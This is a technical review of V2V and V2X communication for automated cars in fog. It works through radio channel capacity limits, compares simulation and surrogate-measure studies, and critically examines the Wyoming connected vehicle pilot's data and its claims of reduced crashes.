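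A 20 MHz LTE-V2X channel with a robust setting can carry about 10.8 Mbit/s of useful data, before subtracting control information. The channel contains 100 resource blocks in every millisecond, and each block has room for about 108 symbols after reference signals and a guard interval. Each symbol carries two bits, one of them for error correction, so the channel can carry about 100 × 108 = 10,800 useful bits per millisecond.

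Cars can't fill a channel completely without many of their messages colliding. If they keep it busy 60% of the time, the 20 MHz in use in the United States carries about 6.5 Mbit/s. All 30 MHz would carry 9.7 Mbit/s, and Europe's 40 MHz would carry 14.4 Mbit/s with 802.11p (four channels × 6 Mbit/s × 0.6). All cars within radio range of each other share this capacity.

If ten cars near the van each sent a lidar grid at 14.4 Mbit/s, they would need 144 Mbit/s in total, before adding message headers, security signatures and repeats. This is 22 times the capacity of the American channel and 10 times that of the European band. One car would use up all the European capacity, leaving none for status messages. Even if every car used the fastest 802.11p mode and all four channels were used without a pause, they would carry only 108 Mbit/s in total.

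Removing weather noise from the grids helps, but ten filtered grids still need 66 Mbit/s in dense fog, when a car most needs its peers' lidar data. The fog reduces the amount to send by about half, but the data would have to shrink by at least 90% to fit the band.

A receiving car could instead request only the part of a peer's grid that it can't sense itself. If that part were 5% of the grid, each sender would need 0.7 Mbit/s, and the European band could carry data from about 20 senders. DenoiseCP-Net's detection scores came from complete grids, so they don't apply to partial grids this small.

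A 60 GHz link could carry much more. Common channels at this frequency are about 2 GHz wide, so 144 Mbit/s would take up only a small part of one. But the antennas have to aim narrow beams at each other, and a vehicle between them can block the signal. The band works much better in fog than in heavy rain, which would cut a 300-metre range by more than a third.

### The equipped share at which the channel fills up

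Status and object messages are small enough for today's radios, but the channel can still fill up as more cars get radios. If cars within 500 metres of each other compete for the channel, each car shares it with the traffic on a kilometre of road. A car that sends both a 350-byte status message and a 1,600-byte object message ten times a second needs 0.156 Mbit/s. If every car does this, the American channel has room for about 41 cars on that kilometre and the European band for about 92.

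The next table converts these numbers into the share of vehicles that are equipped. The motorway has 60 vehicles per kilometre, as in the earlier examples. The traffic jam has 1,000, which is close to 3GPP's worst case for a ten-lane American motorway. The European figures assume that cars can spread their messages over all four channels, which many radios can't do.

| Data sent | Motorway, US | Motorway, Europe | Jam, US | Jam, Europe |
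|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status messages | No limit | No limit | 23% | 51% |
| Status and object messages | 69% | No limit | 4% | 9% |
| Clear-weather lidar grids | None | 2% | None | 0.1% |

"No limit" means all vehicles could send, and "none" means the channel can't carry data from even one car. Using the lower 10 MHz in the United States would raise capacity there for both message types from 41 cars to 62, enough for every vehicle on this motorway.

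The limits for the jam are too strict, because slow traffic needs fewer updates. Under ETSI's rules, a peer surrounded by stopped vehicles has to report each one only once a second. If cars also reduced their status messages to one a second, the European limit for both types would rise from 9% to about 92%. Bad weather can make cars bunch up, which puts more radios in range of each other, but it can also slow them down, which triggers fewer reports.

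When the channel gets busy, ETSI lets cars with multi-channel radios leave the objects with the lowest "value of information" out of their messages. The standard describes several ways to calculate this value; for example, an object can score lower if many other cars have recently reported it or if it has sent its own status messages. This reduces channel load most in clear weather, when many cars detect the same vehicle. In fog fewer cars detect it, so there are fewer duplicate reports to remove.

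One of the methods could work badly for the stopped van because it values an object by how far it has moved since another car last reported it. The van has not moved, so a busy sender would leave it out before any moving vehicle. A receiving car that missed the other car's report would then get no warning from this sender. ETSI suggests an optional limit of ten omissions in a row, but at one report a second, the sender could still leave the van out for ten seconds.

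The capacity limit matters less on an ordinary motorway than it appears from these figures. Near the American limit of 69%, most vehicles broadcast their own positions, and Avedisov and colleagues found that object messages add less than when few vehicles have radios. Cars could then send object messages only about pedestrians, animals, debris and vehicles without radios, which would free much of the channel.

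## Driving and traffic simulations of crash risk

Late and lost messages matter only if they change what the receiving car does, and detection scores don't measure that. Average precision (AP) gives a parked car behind a barrier the same weight as a van stopped in the lane. A box that is accurate enough to brake for can still be counted as wrong, and a phantom object can cause an emergency stop without lowering the score.

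In a closed-loop simulation, the driving software steers and brakes in response to the detected objects, and the simulator then calculates what the sensors measure from the car's new position. In a recorded scene, by contrast, the car follows the same path whatever the detector reports. Detection errors can grow or fade in a closed loop. A car that detects a van ahead late also brakes late, so at the next scan it is closer to the van and moving faster than if it had braked on time. But missing the van in a single scan has no consequences if the car still has plenty of road left.

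Ideally, researchers would run the same autonomous car through the same fog with and without V2V and count the crashes. Most published simulations either use autonomous cars but leave out the weather, or include fog but use human drivers or models of traffic.

### Measuring danger without crashes

Crashes are rare even in simulations, so researchers often use surrogate safety measures instead of counting crashes. The most common is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the difference in their speeds. A car travelling at 25 metres per second, 100 metres from the stopped van, has a time to collision of 4 seconds. Two cars travelling at the same speed have an infinite time to collision, even if they are only 5 metres apart in fog.

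| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Time until impact if both vehicles keep their speed and direction | Ignores close following at equal speeds |
| Time to collision at braking | Gap divided by the follower's speed, as if the vehicle ahead stopped instantly | Can count close following as dangerous even if the follower could stop in time |
| Time exposed | Total time spent below a chosen time to collision | Needless braking can improve it |
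| Post-encroachment time | Time between one vehicle leaving a shared area and another entering it | Applies only where paths overlap |
| Spread of speeds | Standard deviation of the vehicles' speeds | Is zero if everyone drives equally fast, even if that is too fast for the fog |

### Autonomous cars on simulated routes

Guo and colleagues connected four cooperative detectors to the driving software of an autonomous car in the CARLA simulator. They started with 32 routes and kept only those that the car completed without a violation when it had perfect knowledge of its surroundings, so that they could attribute any later crash to perception. All the published collision rates are multiples of one nineteenth, so 19 routes appear to have remained. The table converts the rates into numbers of routes and gives the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed before the first violation,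 reduced by a penalty for each violation.

| System | Routes with a collision: normal / delay / position errors | Driving score: normal / delay / position errors |
|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 7 | 69.1 |
| Raw sharing | 5 / 6 / 8 | 77.1 / 72.9 / 64.2 |
| Object sharing | 5 / 7 / 6 | 78.9 / 71.2 / 74.3 |
| F-Cooper (feature sharing) | 6 / 6 / 8 | 75.9 / 71.2 / 62.5 |
| V2X-ViT (feature sharing) | 5 / 8 / 5 | 81.0 / 65.1 / 77.2 |

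Under normal conditions, every cooperative system had collisions on one or two fewer routes than the car alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Delays or position errors cancelled the benefit for some systems. V2X-ViT had the best score under normal conditions but did worse than the car alone when its data were late. However, even the shortest delays in this test were longer than 469 milliseconds, the maximum message age estimated earlier for LTE-V2X when no messages are lost.

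Object sharing was the only method that kept a higher driving score than the car alone in both tests. It is also the only one of the three levels of sharing that clearly fits today's radio channels. Position errors lowered object sharing's AP@0.5 by 38 points in *CauseCollab*'s detection test, but caused one extra collision in the driving simulation here. The detection and driving tests used different errors and scenes, but a misplaced box may often still be accurate enough for the car to brake when it needs to.

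The methods also ranked differently on detection than on driving. V2X-ViT had the highest driving score under normal conditions, but its AP while driving was lower than that of object sharing, at 54 against 61 on routes without violations and 47 against 51 on routes with them.

Guo and colleagues compared the errors in the last ten seconds of each route with the outcome to find out which errors matter most. They counted a collision, leaving the road or failing to finish as a violation. In the test with position errors, the odds of a violation rose by 17% each time fusion misplaced an object that the car alone had located correctly. In one example, the car misjudged the position of a hidden pedestrian and didn't slow down in time. Delays more often made the system miss objects, such as a car crossing an intersection. The errors didn't necessarily cause the violations, because busy scenes probably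 produce more of both.

Guo and colleagues describe no bad weather on the routes, and their peers would be poorly placed for fog. The peers were roadside units, and a new one appeared every five seconds, 12 metres ahead of the car, so the car always had a peer, but one with almost the same view. If fog limited every sensor to 40 metres, a unit 12 metres ahead would extend the view only to 52 metres. To repeat the test in fog, researchers would also have to degrade each lidar scan while the car is driving, because CARLA doesn't do this.

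### Braking for an object that only a peer has detected

In a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, *Improving Automated Vehicle Safety with Collective Perception*, Yan (2022) tested object sharing between two cars in the CARLA simulator. In two scenarios, a wall or a truck hid a pedestrian. In the third, the view was clear, but an oncoming car was beyond the receiving car's sensor range. The receiving car braked fully as soon as it predicted a collision. Yan ran each scenario 30 times with sharing and 30 times without, and measured how long the time to collision stayed at or below 2 seconds.

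| Scenario | Time exposed, car alone | Time exposed, with a peer |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn, pedestrian behind a wall | 0.21 s | 0.07 s |
| Straight road, pedestrian behind a truck | 0.65 s | 0.23 s |
| Left turn, oncoming car beyond sensor range | 0.80 s | 0.02 s |

The third scenario is the closest to driving in fog, although Yan did not simulate weather. The receiving car approached an intersection at 50 km/h to turn left, while an oncoming car approached at 100 km/h. All sensors had a range of 100 metres, and the peer was 45 metres ahead of the receiving car. Without the peer, the receiving car stopped inside the intersection, dangerously close to the oncoming car's path. With the peer, it stopped before entering the intersection.

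At these speeds, the two cars approach each other at 42 metres per second. In clear air, the receiving car alone detects the other car 2.4 seconds before they meet. If fog cut the range of all sensors to 40 metres, this would fall to 1 second. The peer, if still 45 metres ahead, would extend it to 2 seconds, making up for most of the time lost to fog.

The thesis also shows how a surrogate measure can make bad driving look safer. In one version, the receiving car used the peer's data without first combining them with its own to reduce position errors. This version located pedestrians less accurately but had a better time to collision in the first scenario. Yan suggests that false alarms made the car brake earlier. The system did not filter out false alarms, and the test did not measure the risk of rear-end collisions from needless stops. Yan also assumed that messages arrived without delay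 and simulated the detections instead of running a real detector.

Researchers who use established scenarios are less likely to choose ones that happen to favour V2V. *CarlaNCAP* (Gamerdinger et al., 2025) uses scenarios from Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, to measure how much roadside sensors protect pedestrians and cyclists.

*Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* proposes a less drastic response than full braking. Outside information about a hazard can put the car into a "cautious state", in which it slows down at a comfortable rate, but the car takes any other safety-critical action only after its own sensors confirm the hazard. In simulations of an automated lane-keeping system, this rule gave the car more time to react and made braking more comfortable, even when the outside information was unreliable.

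The earlier wet-road example shows why this can work. A car travelling at 100 km/h receives a warning about the van from 190 metres away, but its own sensors reach only 60 metres. If it reacts in half a second and brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it slows to 71 km/h about 80 metres before the van. That is the highest speed at which it can stop within its own sensor range, so it can wait for its sensors to confirm the van. If the warning is false, the car loses a little time but avoids an unnecessary emergency stop. The rule helps less on very slippery snow, where the car can brake at only about 2 m/s².

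### Safer driving or faster driving

A car can also use shared data to save time. *Impact analysis of cooperative perception on the performance of automated driving in unsignalized roundabouts* (Zainudin, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) combined CARLA, which controlled one autonomous car, with the traffic simulator SUMO, which generated the human-driven vehicles around it. The car drove through a roundabout 1,000 times at each of six traffic levels, with and without data from a roadside unit.

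Without the roadside unit, the car stopped at the entrance whenever another vehicle was in a set area of the roundabout. With the unit, it also received every vehicle's position, speed and intended exit ten times a second, so it could enter without stopping if no other vehicle would cross its path. In the heaviest traffic, the share of journeys on which it had to stop fell from 70% to 35%.

Time to collision and post-encroachment time did not change significantly, and Zainudin and colleagues conclude that the car saved time without compromising safety. However, they set their analysis tool to record only encounters with a time to collision below 3 seconds or a post-encroachment time below 5 seconds, so the comparison shows how serious these encounters were but not how often they happened.

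Much of the time saved came from knowing the other drivers' intended exits, which sensors can't measure directly. A less cautious car would have gained less, because it would have stopped less often without V2V. In fog, a car could lose the safety benefit of V2V by driving faster.

Zainudin and colleagues did not simulate weather, but they gave the car's own sensors a range of only 50 metres, close to the longest lidar range measured in fog. Range was probably not the main limit, because the roundabout had a radius of 15 metres. The sensors made no errors within 50 metres. All the other vehicles had radios, and every message arrived without delay or errors.

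### Perfect and realistic messages

In *Assessing the Safety Impacts of Cooperative Awareness for Automated Driving* (2025), researchers at RWTH Aachen University simulated autonomous cars at city intersections where obstructions blocked the view. The cars received cooperative awareness messages (CAMs) from other vehicles. More crashes occurred when the messages were as accurate as real ones recorded in traffic than when they were ideal.

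Simulations with perfect messages can therefore overstate the benefit of V2V. The study compares two kinds of message with each other, so it doesn't show that realistic messages are worse than none. It covers obstructions rather than weather, but position errors in status messages would matter at least as much in fog, when the receiving car may have no detection of its own to correct them. *Modelling Collective Perception to Assess Safety Impacts of Connected and Automated Driving* (Sonntag, Mallipudi and Eckstein, 2025), a separate study from the same institute, models shared detections for the same purpose.

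Object messages are harder to model because their contents depend on the sender's sensors. *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (2026) points out that existing work treats perception and communication separately, although the benefit depends on how they interact. For example, a simulation that adds a fixed message size and delay to clear-weather detections would not account for object messages getting shorter in fog.

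The benefit of a message also depends on what the car can do without it. iMOVE Australia's *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving (CHAD) safety study* (2023) compared an automated vehicle with and without V2X messages when a pedestrian was hidden at an intersection with traffic lights. The vehicle stopped in time in both cases, but the messages lowered the likelihood of a rear-end crash by 20%. An earlier warning can give the car more time to brake, which also helps the driver behind. A study that counts only collisions with the hazard would not measure this benefit.

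### Human drivers and V2V warnings in fog

In 2008, a 70-vehicle pile-up in fog in Florida killed five people. In *The Impact of Connected Vehicle Market Penetration and Connectivity Levels on Traffic Safety*, Abdel-Aty, Wu and Wang (2018) used a driving simulator to test whether V2V warnings could help prevent such crashes. They recruited 54 people aged 18 to 75. Six older participants dropped out because of motion sickness, which left 48.

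Half of the participants drove in moderate fog with a visibility of 91 metres, and the other half in dense fog with a visibility of 30 metres. They followed a car travelling at 80 km/h for about a mile in the fog, until it braked hard at 4.9 m/s². Each participant did this three times in random order, once with no warning, once with the words "Slow Vehicle Ahead" displayed in their view, and once with both the text and a beep. The warning appeared once the lead car was braking and less than 122 metres away, before the driver could see its brake lights.

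Drivers began to lift their foot from the accelerator 1.1 seconds earlier with a text warning and 1.4 seconds earlier with the text and a beep. At 80 km/h, a car travels 24 metres in 1.1 seconds. With warnings, drivers also took about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds longer to reach maximum brake pressure, which suggests smoother braking. The smallest time to collision, adjusted for both cars' acceleration, rose from 3.3 seconds without a warning to 3.9 with the text. Adding the beep made no significant difference.

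Drivers' maximum brake pedal pressure was 57% higher in dense fog than in moderate fog, but the warnings did not significantly change it. The researchers used a 10% significance level, which is less strict than the usual 5%. The journal article on the experiment, *Effects Of Crash Warning Systems On Rear-End Crash Avoidance Behavior Under Fog Conditions* (Wu, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2018), concludes that warnings can reduce the probability of rear-end crashes. This is an inference from braking behaviour and time to collision, since the full report gives no crash counts.

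The warnings helped because drivers received a signal earlier, not because they reacted to it faster. With or without V2V, drivers took an average of 2.2 seconds to brake after the first signal, which was either the brake lights or the warning.

An autonomous car would already save about 1.7 seconds by reacting in half a second, so the drivers' results do not transfer to it directly. But it could still benefit from an earlier signal if fog hides the car ahead. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed with a gap G between them, and the following car's sensors have a shorter range S. If the lead car brakes at a constant rate a, the gap shrinks by ½at² in a time t. The following car therefore can't detect the lead car until

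t = √(2(G − S)/a)

Abdel-Aty and colleagues derive this formula for human drivers, where S is the distance they can see. With a gap of 60 metres, a range of 30 metres and the braking rate from their experiment, the delay is 3.5 seconds. By then the lead car has slowed from 80 to 19 km/h. If the following car reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard, it hits the lead car at about 60 km/h. If it instead receives a status message 0.1 seconds after the lead car starts braking, it needs only 13 of the 60 metres to avoid a crash.

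Radar could provide almost the same protection as V2V, because it can measure the lead car's speed through 60 metres of fog. V2V would therefore add the most when the following car has no radar, when ice blocks its radar, or when the braking starts several vehicles ahead.

### Traffic on a foggy motorway

A warning that makes one car slow down also affects the traffic behind it. To study this, Abdel-Aty and colleagues simulated 15 kilometres of Interstate 4 in Florida, with a crash blocking two of the three lanes. They adjusted their traffic model to match a foggy morning in February 2016, when visibility was between 45 and 88 metres. This required shortening drivers' preferred time gap from 0.9 to 0.7 seconds. Earlier research had also found that some drivers follow more closely in fog, perhaps to keep the car ahead in sight.

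The simulations compared traffic without V2V to traffic in which every vehicle had it. They also tested variable speed limits, which roadside signs lowered to match the visibility and the speed of the traffic ahead. The table shows the change in rear-end crash risk, estimated as the share of measurements with a time to collision at braking below 2 seconds. Drivers always obeyed the speed limits in these runs. "Heavy traffic" means three times as many vehicles as "light traffic".

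| Measure taken | Risk, light traffic | Risk, heavy traffic | Travel time, light traffic | Travel time, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2V | −34.6% | −2.5% | −3.8% | −64.3% |
| Variable speed limits | −29.5% | −6.3% | +26.9% | +3.5% |
| Both | −48.7% | −6.6% | +22.8% | −55.2% |

The largest of these reductions, 48.7%, appears in the full title of a US Department of Transportation summary, *Simulation Study Estimates a Combination of Connected Vehicle Control and Variable Speed ...* (2022). The figure applies only to light traffic and is for dangerous gaps and speeds, not crashes.

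Part of the benefit also comes from how the researchers calculated the risk. For two vehicles with V2V, they divided the actual gap by the following vehicle's speed. For all other pairs, they used the visibility distance instead of the gap if it was shorter. For a car travelling at 25 metres per second, 100 metres behind another, with a visibility of 45 metres, the result without V2V is 1.8 seconds, which counts as dangerous. With V2V it is 4 seconds, which counts as safe, even if the car drives the same way. This method assumes that the message always arrives and that the driver always makes good use of it.

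The calculation also helps to explain why V2V made so little difference in heavy traffic. Gaps there are often shorter than the visibility distance, so both methods give the same value. Some of V2V's benefit may also have been offset because the researchers assumed that drivers with V2V would prefer a time gap of only 0.6 seconds. At 25 metres per second, the model's desired gap is 17 metres, and the time to collision at braking is 0.7 seconds. A car at this speed travels 37 metres during the model's assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds. The shorter gaps help to explain the large saving in travel time, but they leave little time to respond if a message arrives late.

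An autonomous car with a reaction time of half a second could follow more safely at that distance than a human driver. The traffic model does not test this, because it has no sensors, detection errors or driving software. It can show how a stream of traffic might respond if cars obeyed certain rules, but not whether an autonomous car could obey them in fog.

### Platoons and the equipped share

The first Interstate 4 simulation tested only traffic in which 0% or 100% of vehicles had V2V. *Understanding the Highway Safety Benefits of Different Approaches of Connected Vehicles* examined the shares in between on a segment of the same motorway. Vehicles with V2V drove individually in one version and in platoons in the other. The study measured the spread of speeds and of gaps between vehicles, and an index of rear-end crash risk.

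Safety improved in both versions as the share of vehicles with V2V rose. The improvement over ordinary traffic was significant once that share reached 30%, and platoons did significantly better than individual vehicles once it reached 50%. Average speed also improved.

Platoons probably need a higher share of vehicles with V2V because they depend on those vehicles being close together. If equipped vehicles are spread randomly, the chance that a vehicle and the one directly ahead of it both have V2V is 9% at a share of 30%, and 25% at a share of 50%. Equipped vehicles can change lanes to join a platoon, but this is easier when there are more of them.

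The 30% threshold applies to the traffic as a whole. A single autonomous car can benefit at a much lower share if the stopped van, or a vehicle near it, has a radio. The threshold also depends on how small an improvement the statistical test can detect, so V2V may still have an effect at 20%.

Two of the three measures, the spread of speeds and the spread of gaps, improve when vehicles drive more uniformly. Equal speeds reduce the chance that one vehicle catches up with another, and evenly spaced vehicles are less likely to brake suddenly. But if every vehicle drove at 100 km/h with the same 20-metre gap, both spreads would be zero, and a van stopped in the fog could still cause a pile-up. The study also assumed that vehicles with V2V would follow its driving model in fog. If messages arrived late or not at all, vehicles in a tightly spaced platoon would have less time to react than vehicles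 driving farther apart.

The radio channel is most likely to be full at a motorway bottleneck where every vehicle has V2V. In the earlier calculation for a ten-lane jam, the American channel could carry status messages from only 23% of vehicles if each sent ten a second. A traffic simulation that assumes perfect messages would show the greatest benefit when all vehicles are equipped, which is also when real messages would be most likely to collide.

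Simulations of other roads and weather also suggest that V2V helps, but they have similar limits. US DOT's *Simulation Study Estimates That a Fleet of Connected Vehicles Would Improve Safety* (2022) summarises simulations of road networks in Wyoming and Chicago. Its main result is a 20% improvement in inverse time to collision in severe weather, on top of the benefit of other measures for managing traffic in bad weather. Inverse time to collision is higher when a collision is closer, and a 20% improvement in it does not mean 20% fewer crashes.

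*Safety Impact of Connected Vehicles on Driver Behavior in Rural Work Zones*, by Adomah, Bakhshi and Ahmed, used people's behaviour in a driving simulator to set up a traffic simulation of roadworks in fog, so the simulated drivers' responses to warnings were based on observation. Researchers could do the same for autonomous cars. A closed-loop simulation with degraded sensors and realistic messages could show how such a car brakes in fog, and a traffic model could then use that behaviour to estimate the effect on surrounding vehicles.

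## Road trials and cars in use

Road trials include problems that simulations leave out, such as drivers who ignore warnings, displays that are switched off and long stretches of road with no other equipped vehicle. The most relevant trial for bad weather took place on Interstate 80 in Wyoming. It tested warnings rather than autonomous driving, because the trucks, patrol cars and snowplows all had human drivers.

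### The Wyoming pilot

Interstate 80 crosses Wyoming for 402 miles (647 kilometres), all of it more than 1,800 metres above sea level. Trucks make up 30% to 55% of the traffic in a typical year. In winters with strong winds, crash rates have been three to five times as high as in summer, and the wind overturned 200 trucks within four years, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Lessons learned drawn from the Wyoming DOT Connected Vehicle Pilot's Performance Measurement* (2018).

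The state's transport department installed 76 roadside units and equipped 327 vehicles with radios: 169 heavy commercial trucks, 66 highway patrol vehicles, 53 snowplows, 21 medium-duty vehicles and 18 cars from the state's pool. The department and its partners describe the system and its results in *Connected Vehicle Pilot Final System Performance Measurement and Evaluation* (Garcia, Ureña Serulle et al., 2022).

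In the V2V part, an equipped vehicle used status messages to calculate whether it was likely to run into the equipped vehicle ahead. If so, a tablet in the cab warned the driver, but the system did not brake. A second version warned of an equipped vehicle parked on the shoulder or in the next lane. Garcia and colleagues consider the warnings especially important when snowplows are moving more slowly than the traffic behind them or when visibility is poor. Both vehicles needed a radio because the vehicles did not share detections of other vehicles.

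The V2I part sent alerts about weather, roadworks, speed limits and traffic. Some patrol cars and snowplows carried weather sensors, and software called Pikalert combined their data with data from other weather sources. The state's traffic centre then sent alerts through the roadside units and by satellite. The satellite link was important because the roadside units were on average 8.5 kilometres apart, far beyond the range of a short-range radio.

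These alerts covered much larger areas and longer periods than a V2V warning about a stopped van. During the pilot, the average time between updates to the state's road condition reports fell from 3.9 to 3.2 hours, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Wyoming CV Pilot Found that Over 50 Percent of Drivers Given* (2023). Updates at that interval are useful for a snowstorm but too slow for a fog bank that forms in minutes.

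### Did drivers slow down?

Garcia and colleagues studied how drivers responded to three kinds of alert. They left out snowplows and patrol cars, whose drivers behave differently from other motorists.

| Alert | Period | Cases | Slowed down | Stopped or left the road | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High wind | 22 June 2021 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Roadworks | June 2021 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Winter storm | 2 February 2022 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

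The finding that half of drivers slowed down after a winter storm alert is based on only four drivers, two of whom slowed down. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 93% (a 95% confidence interval). The system issued 1,047 winter weather alerts that day, but nearly all were unusable for this analysis. To protect drivers' privacy, the alert records did not identify the vehicle, so the researchers had to match alerts to vehicles by time and place. They found no suitable match in two of the three stretches of road they examined.

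Even a large sample would not show that the alerts made drivers slow down. Drivers who received an ice alert could often see the ice, and some would have slowed down anyway. Garcia and colleagues had no comparable group of drivers without alerts, and they could not tell whether the tablet was switched on.

Later summaries omit the small sample sizes. According to the federal summary's title, more than 50% of drivers who received a roadworks or winter weather alert reduced their speed. In the two samples combined, 10 of 20 drivers slowed down, exactly half, and another left the motorway. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program* (2024) repeats the 50% figure as one of the programme's main safety benefits.

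Garcia and colleagues used far more data to compare the speeds of equipped vehicles, again excluding snowplows and patrol cars, with those of other vehicles that passed the same roadside sensors within a few minutes. Overall, 66% of the equipped vehicles drove no more than 5 miles per hour (8 km/h) above the limit, compared with 61% of the others. But the equipped vehicles were mostly commercial trucks, which may keep to the limit more often than cars regardless of alerts.

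In bad weather, equipped vehicles were instead less likely to drive below the posted limit (55%, compared with 62% of other vehicles). Only 84 observations were of equipped vehicles in bad weather, so this difference could be due to chance. Either way, the speed data provide no evidence that V2V or the weather alerts slowed drivers in the conditions for which Wyoming built the system.

### No reported crashes

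The state received no reports of crashes involving equipped vehicles from December 2020 to February 2022. How impressive this is depends on how far the vehicles drove and how reliably their owners reported crashes.

In the last year of this period, the corridor had 0.70 crashes per million vehicle miles, with an average of 1.43 vehicles in each, so a typical vehicle was involved in about one crash per million miles. If the equipped vehicles had the same risk, the chance of no crashes would fall to 5% after three million combined miles. That is about 9,200 miles (15,000 kilometres) per vehicle, which a long-distance truck can cover in a few months, although not all of it on this road.

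So the fleet may well have driven far enough that having no crashes would be unusual. However, the state relied on fleet managers to report crashes, and minor ones could easily have gone unreported. Professional drivers of well-maintained vehicles may also crash less often than average. The count of zero therefore doesn't show whether the warnings prevented any crashes.

Garcia and colleagues also compared crashes on the whole corridor before and after the pilot began. The "after" period runs from March 2021 to February 2022, and the baselines come from various years between 2010 and 2017.

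| Measure, all traffic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million vehicle miles | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Truck crashes per million truck miles | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Crashes per million vehicle miles at roadworks | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Vehicles per crash | 1.29 | 1.43 |
| Share of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone | 4.4% | 5.2% |

The overall crash rate fell by 18.6%, and the report lists its goal of reducing crashes as achieved. But there were too few equipped vehicles to have directly caused a drop this large. Garcia and colleagues estimate that these vehicles made up 2.3% of the traffic. Even if every one of them had avoided every crash, total crashes would have fallen by only about 3%. The 2.3% is probably too high, because the researchers counted other traffic only in five-minute periods in which an equipped vehicle passed.

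The pilot could have helped other drivers indirectly, since the state used data from the equipped vehicles to set variable speed limits and update its public road information. However, average traffic speed was about 1 metre per second higher in early 2022 than in early 2017. Weather could also explain the change in crashes, because one winter can be much milder than the next. The researchers warn that it is impossible to draw conclusions from a single year, because crash numbers tend to return to their average after unusual years.

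One of the report's larger claims, that crashes fell 42% from 2,528 a year before the pilot to 1,463, probably contains a calculation error. The earlier average comes from dividing 12,641 crashes by five years, but elsewhere the report gives 12,641 as the total for the eight years from 2010 to 2017. Dividing by eight gives 1,580 a year, which fits the published crash rates much better and would make the reduction 7%.

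### The independent evaluation of the collision warnings

The federal government asked its Volpe research centre to evaluate the pilot separately. Chupp, Lam and Najm (2022) reported the evaluation in *Limited Analysis of the Wyoming Department of Transportation Connected Vehicle Pilot Safety*. It covers January to April 2022, and they call it limited because they had little time.

The analysis started with 197,812 records of collision warnings. Most were repeats within the same encounter, so warnings less than 30 seconds apart were combined, which left 490 separate events. Of these, 327 were judged valid (coincidentally also the number of equipped vehicles). Of the other 163 events, 156 had missing or implausible data, and only 6 were clearly invalid, for example because the vehicles were moving apart. In the remaining event, one vehicle was following another at nearly the same speed.

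"Valid" here means only that the rear vehicle was going at least 5 miles per hour and approaching the other at 2.5 miles per hour (4 km/h) or more. Chupp and colleagues had not yet calculated the distance between the vehicles or checked whether they were in the same lane, so some of the 327 warnings could have been about a vehicle that was far ahead or in another lane.

In 98 of the 327 events (30%), the driver resolved the conflict within 10 seconds, meaning that the closing speed dropped below 2.5 miles per hour. The 10-second limit explains much of this low share. The closing speed averaged 12 m/s, and drivers who slowed down braked at an average of 1.1 m/s², a rate that takes about 11 seconds to remove the difference in speed. A driver who responded sensibly to a typical warning would therefore count as not having resolved the conflict, as would a driver who changed lanes and passed the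 slower vehicle.

The results for different closing speeds fit this explanation. Drivers resolved 69 of 112 conflicts with closing speeds below 8 metres per second, but only 3 of 78 with closing speeds above 16.

In 85% of the events, the driver slowed down by at least 5 miles per hour within 10 seconds, and those who did took an average of 2 seconds to lose that much speed. But this could again have happened without a warning. When Garcia and colleagues examined collision warnings from the first half of February 2022, they found ten separate events on the motorway:

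- Five involved two patrol vehicles that were following each other closely or stopping beside each other.
- Four involved one patrol vehicle, with no other equipped vehicle nearby in the data available at the time.
- One involved two vehicles from partner fleets. The faster driver slowed down, then passed.

If this sample is typical, many of the drivers in the Volpe analysis were police officers who already meant to stop behind a colleague and would have slowed down anyway. The sample also suggests that V2V rarely had a chance to help ordinary drivers. In two weeks of winter on a 647-kilometre road, it included only one encounter between two vehicles that did not belong to the state. If 2.3% of vehicles have radios, both vehicles in a random encounter would have them in only about one in 1,900 cases.

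A better design would have included a period in which the system recorded when it would have warned the driver but showed nothing. Researchers could then have compared how hard drivers braked, and how close they came to the vehicle ahead, with and without the warning. Chupp and colleagues point out that the Wyoming pilot had no such period for the equipped vehicles. They also did not study how drivers responded to the 83,408 weather alerts. Because they analysed all weather together, their results don't show whether the collision warnings worked better or worse in snow or fog.

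Silent warnings would allow researchers to measure changes in driving, but measuring changes in crashes would take a much larger fleet. If vehicles without V2V crashed once per million miles, and V2V prevented one in five of those crashes, a trial would need about 350 million miles with V2V and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Wyoming's 327 vehicles, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take almost 11 years to cover the miles with V2V alone. Wyoming's pilot could show that the equipment worked in a harsh climate, but it was too small to detect an effect of this size on crashes.

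The V2V warnings were due to end in the summer of 2022, when Wyoming planned to switch off its 802.11p radios because of the new American spectrum rules. The Wyoming Department of Transportation (2020) had told legislators in a briefing that it bought units able to use either 802.11p or the cellular technology that replaced it. The department could also send its weather and road alerts by satellite, so these alerts did not depend on the short-range radios.

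### Automated vehicles in ROADVIEW

The European research project ROADVIEW worked on automated vehicles in rain, fog and snow. It ran for four years, with 15 partners in seven countries and a budget of €9.7 million. The partners presented their results on 19 August 2026 at a test centre in Roding, Germany, whose weather hall can produce up to 120 millimetres of rain an hour and fog with a visibility of about 7 metres.

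If fog that thick let a car detect obstacles only 7 metres ahead on a wet road, the stopping-distance formula would limit the car to about 21 km/h.

The clearest measured result comes from a filter ROADVIEW developed to remove false lidar returns caused by rain, fog and snow. It improved object detection by up to 2% and semantic segmentation, which assigns each lidar point to a category such as road or vehicle, by about 5%. It is unclear from ROADVIEW's announcement whether these are percentage points or relative improvements. Either way, the detection gain is much smaller than the one Ma and colleagues achieved in simulated weather, but standard filters made results worse on their real recordings, so even a small gain is useful. The ROADVIEW filter improves a single vehicle's own sensing, so these results don't measure the benefit of V2V.

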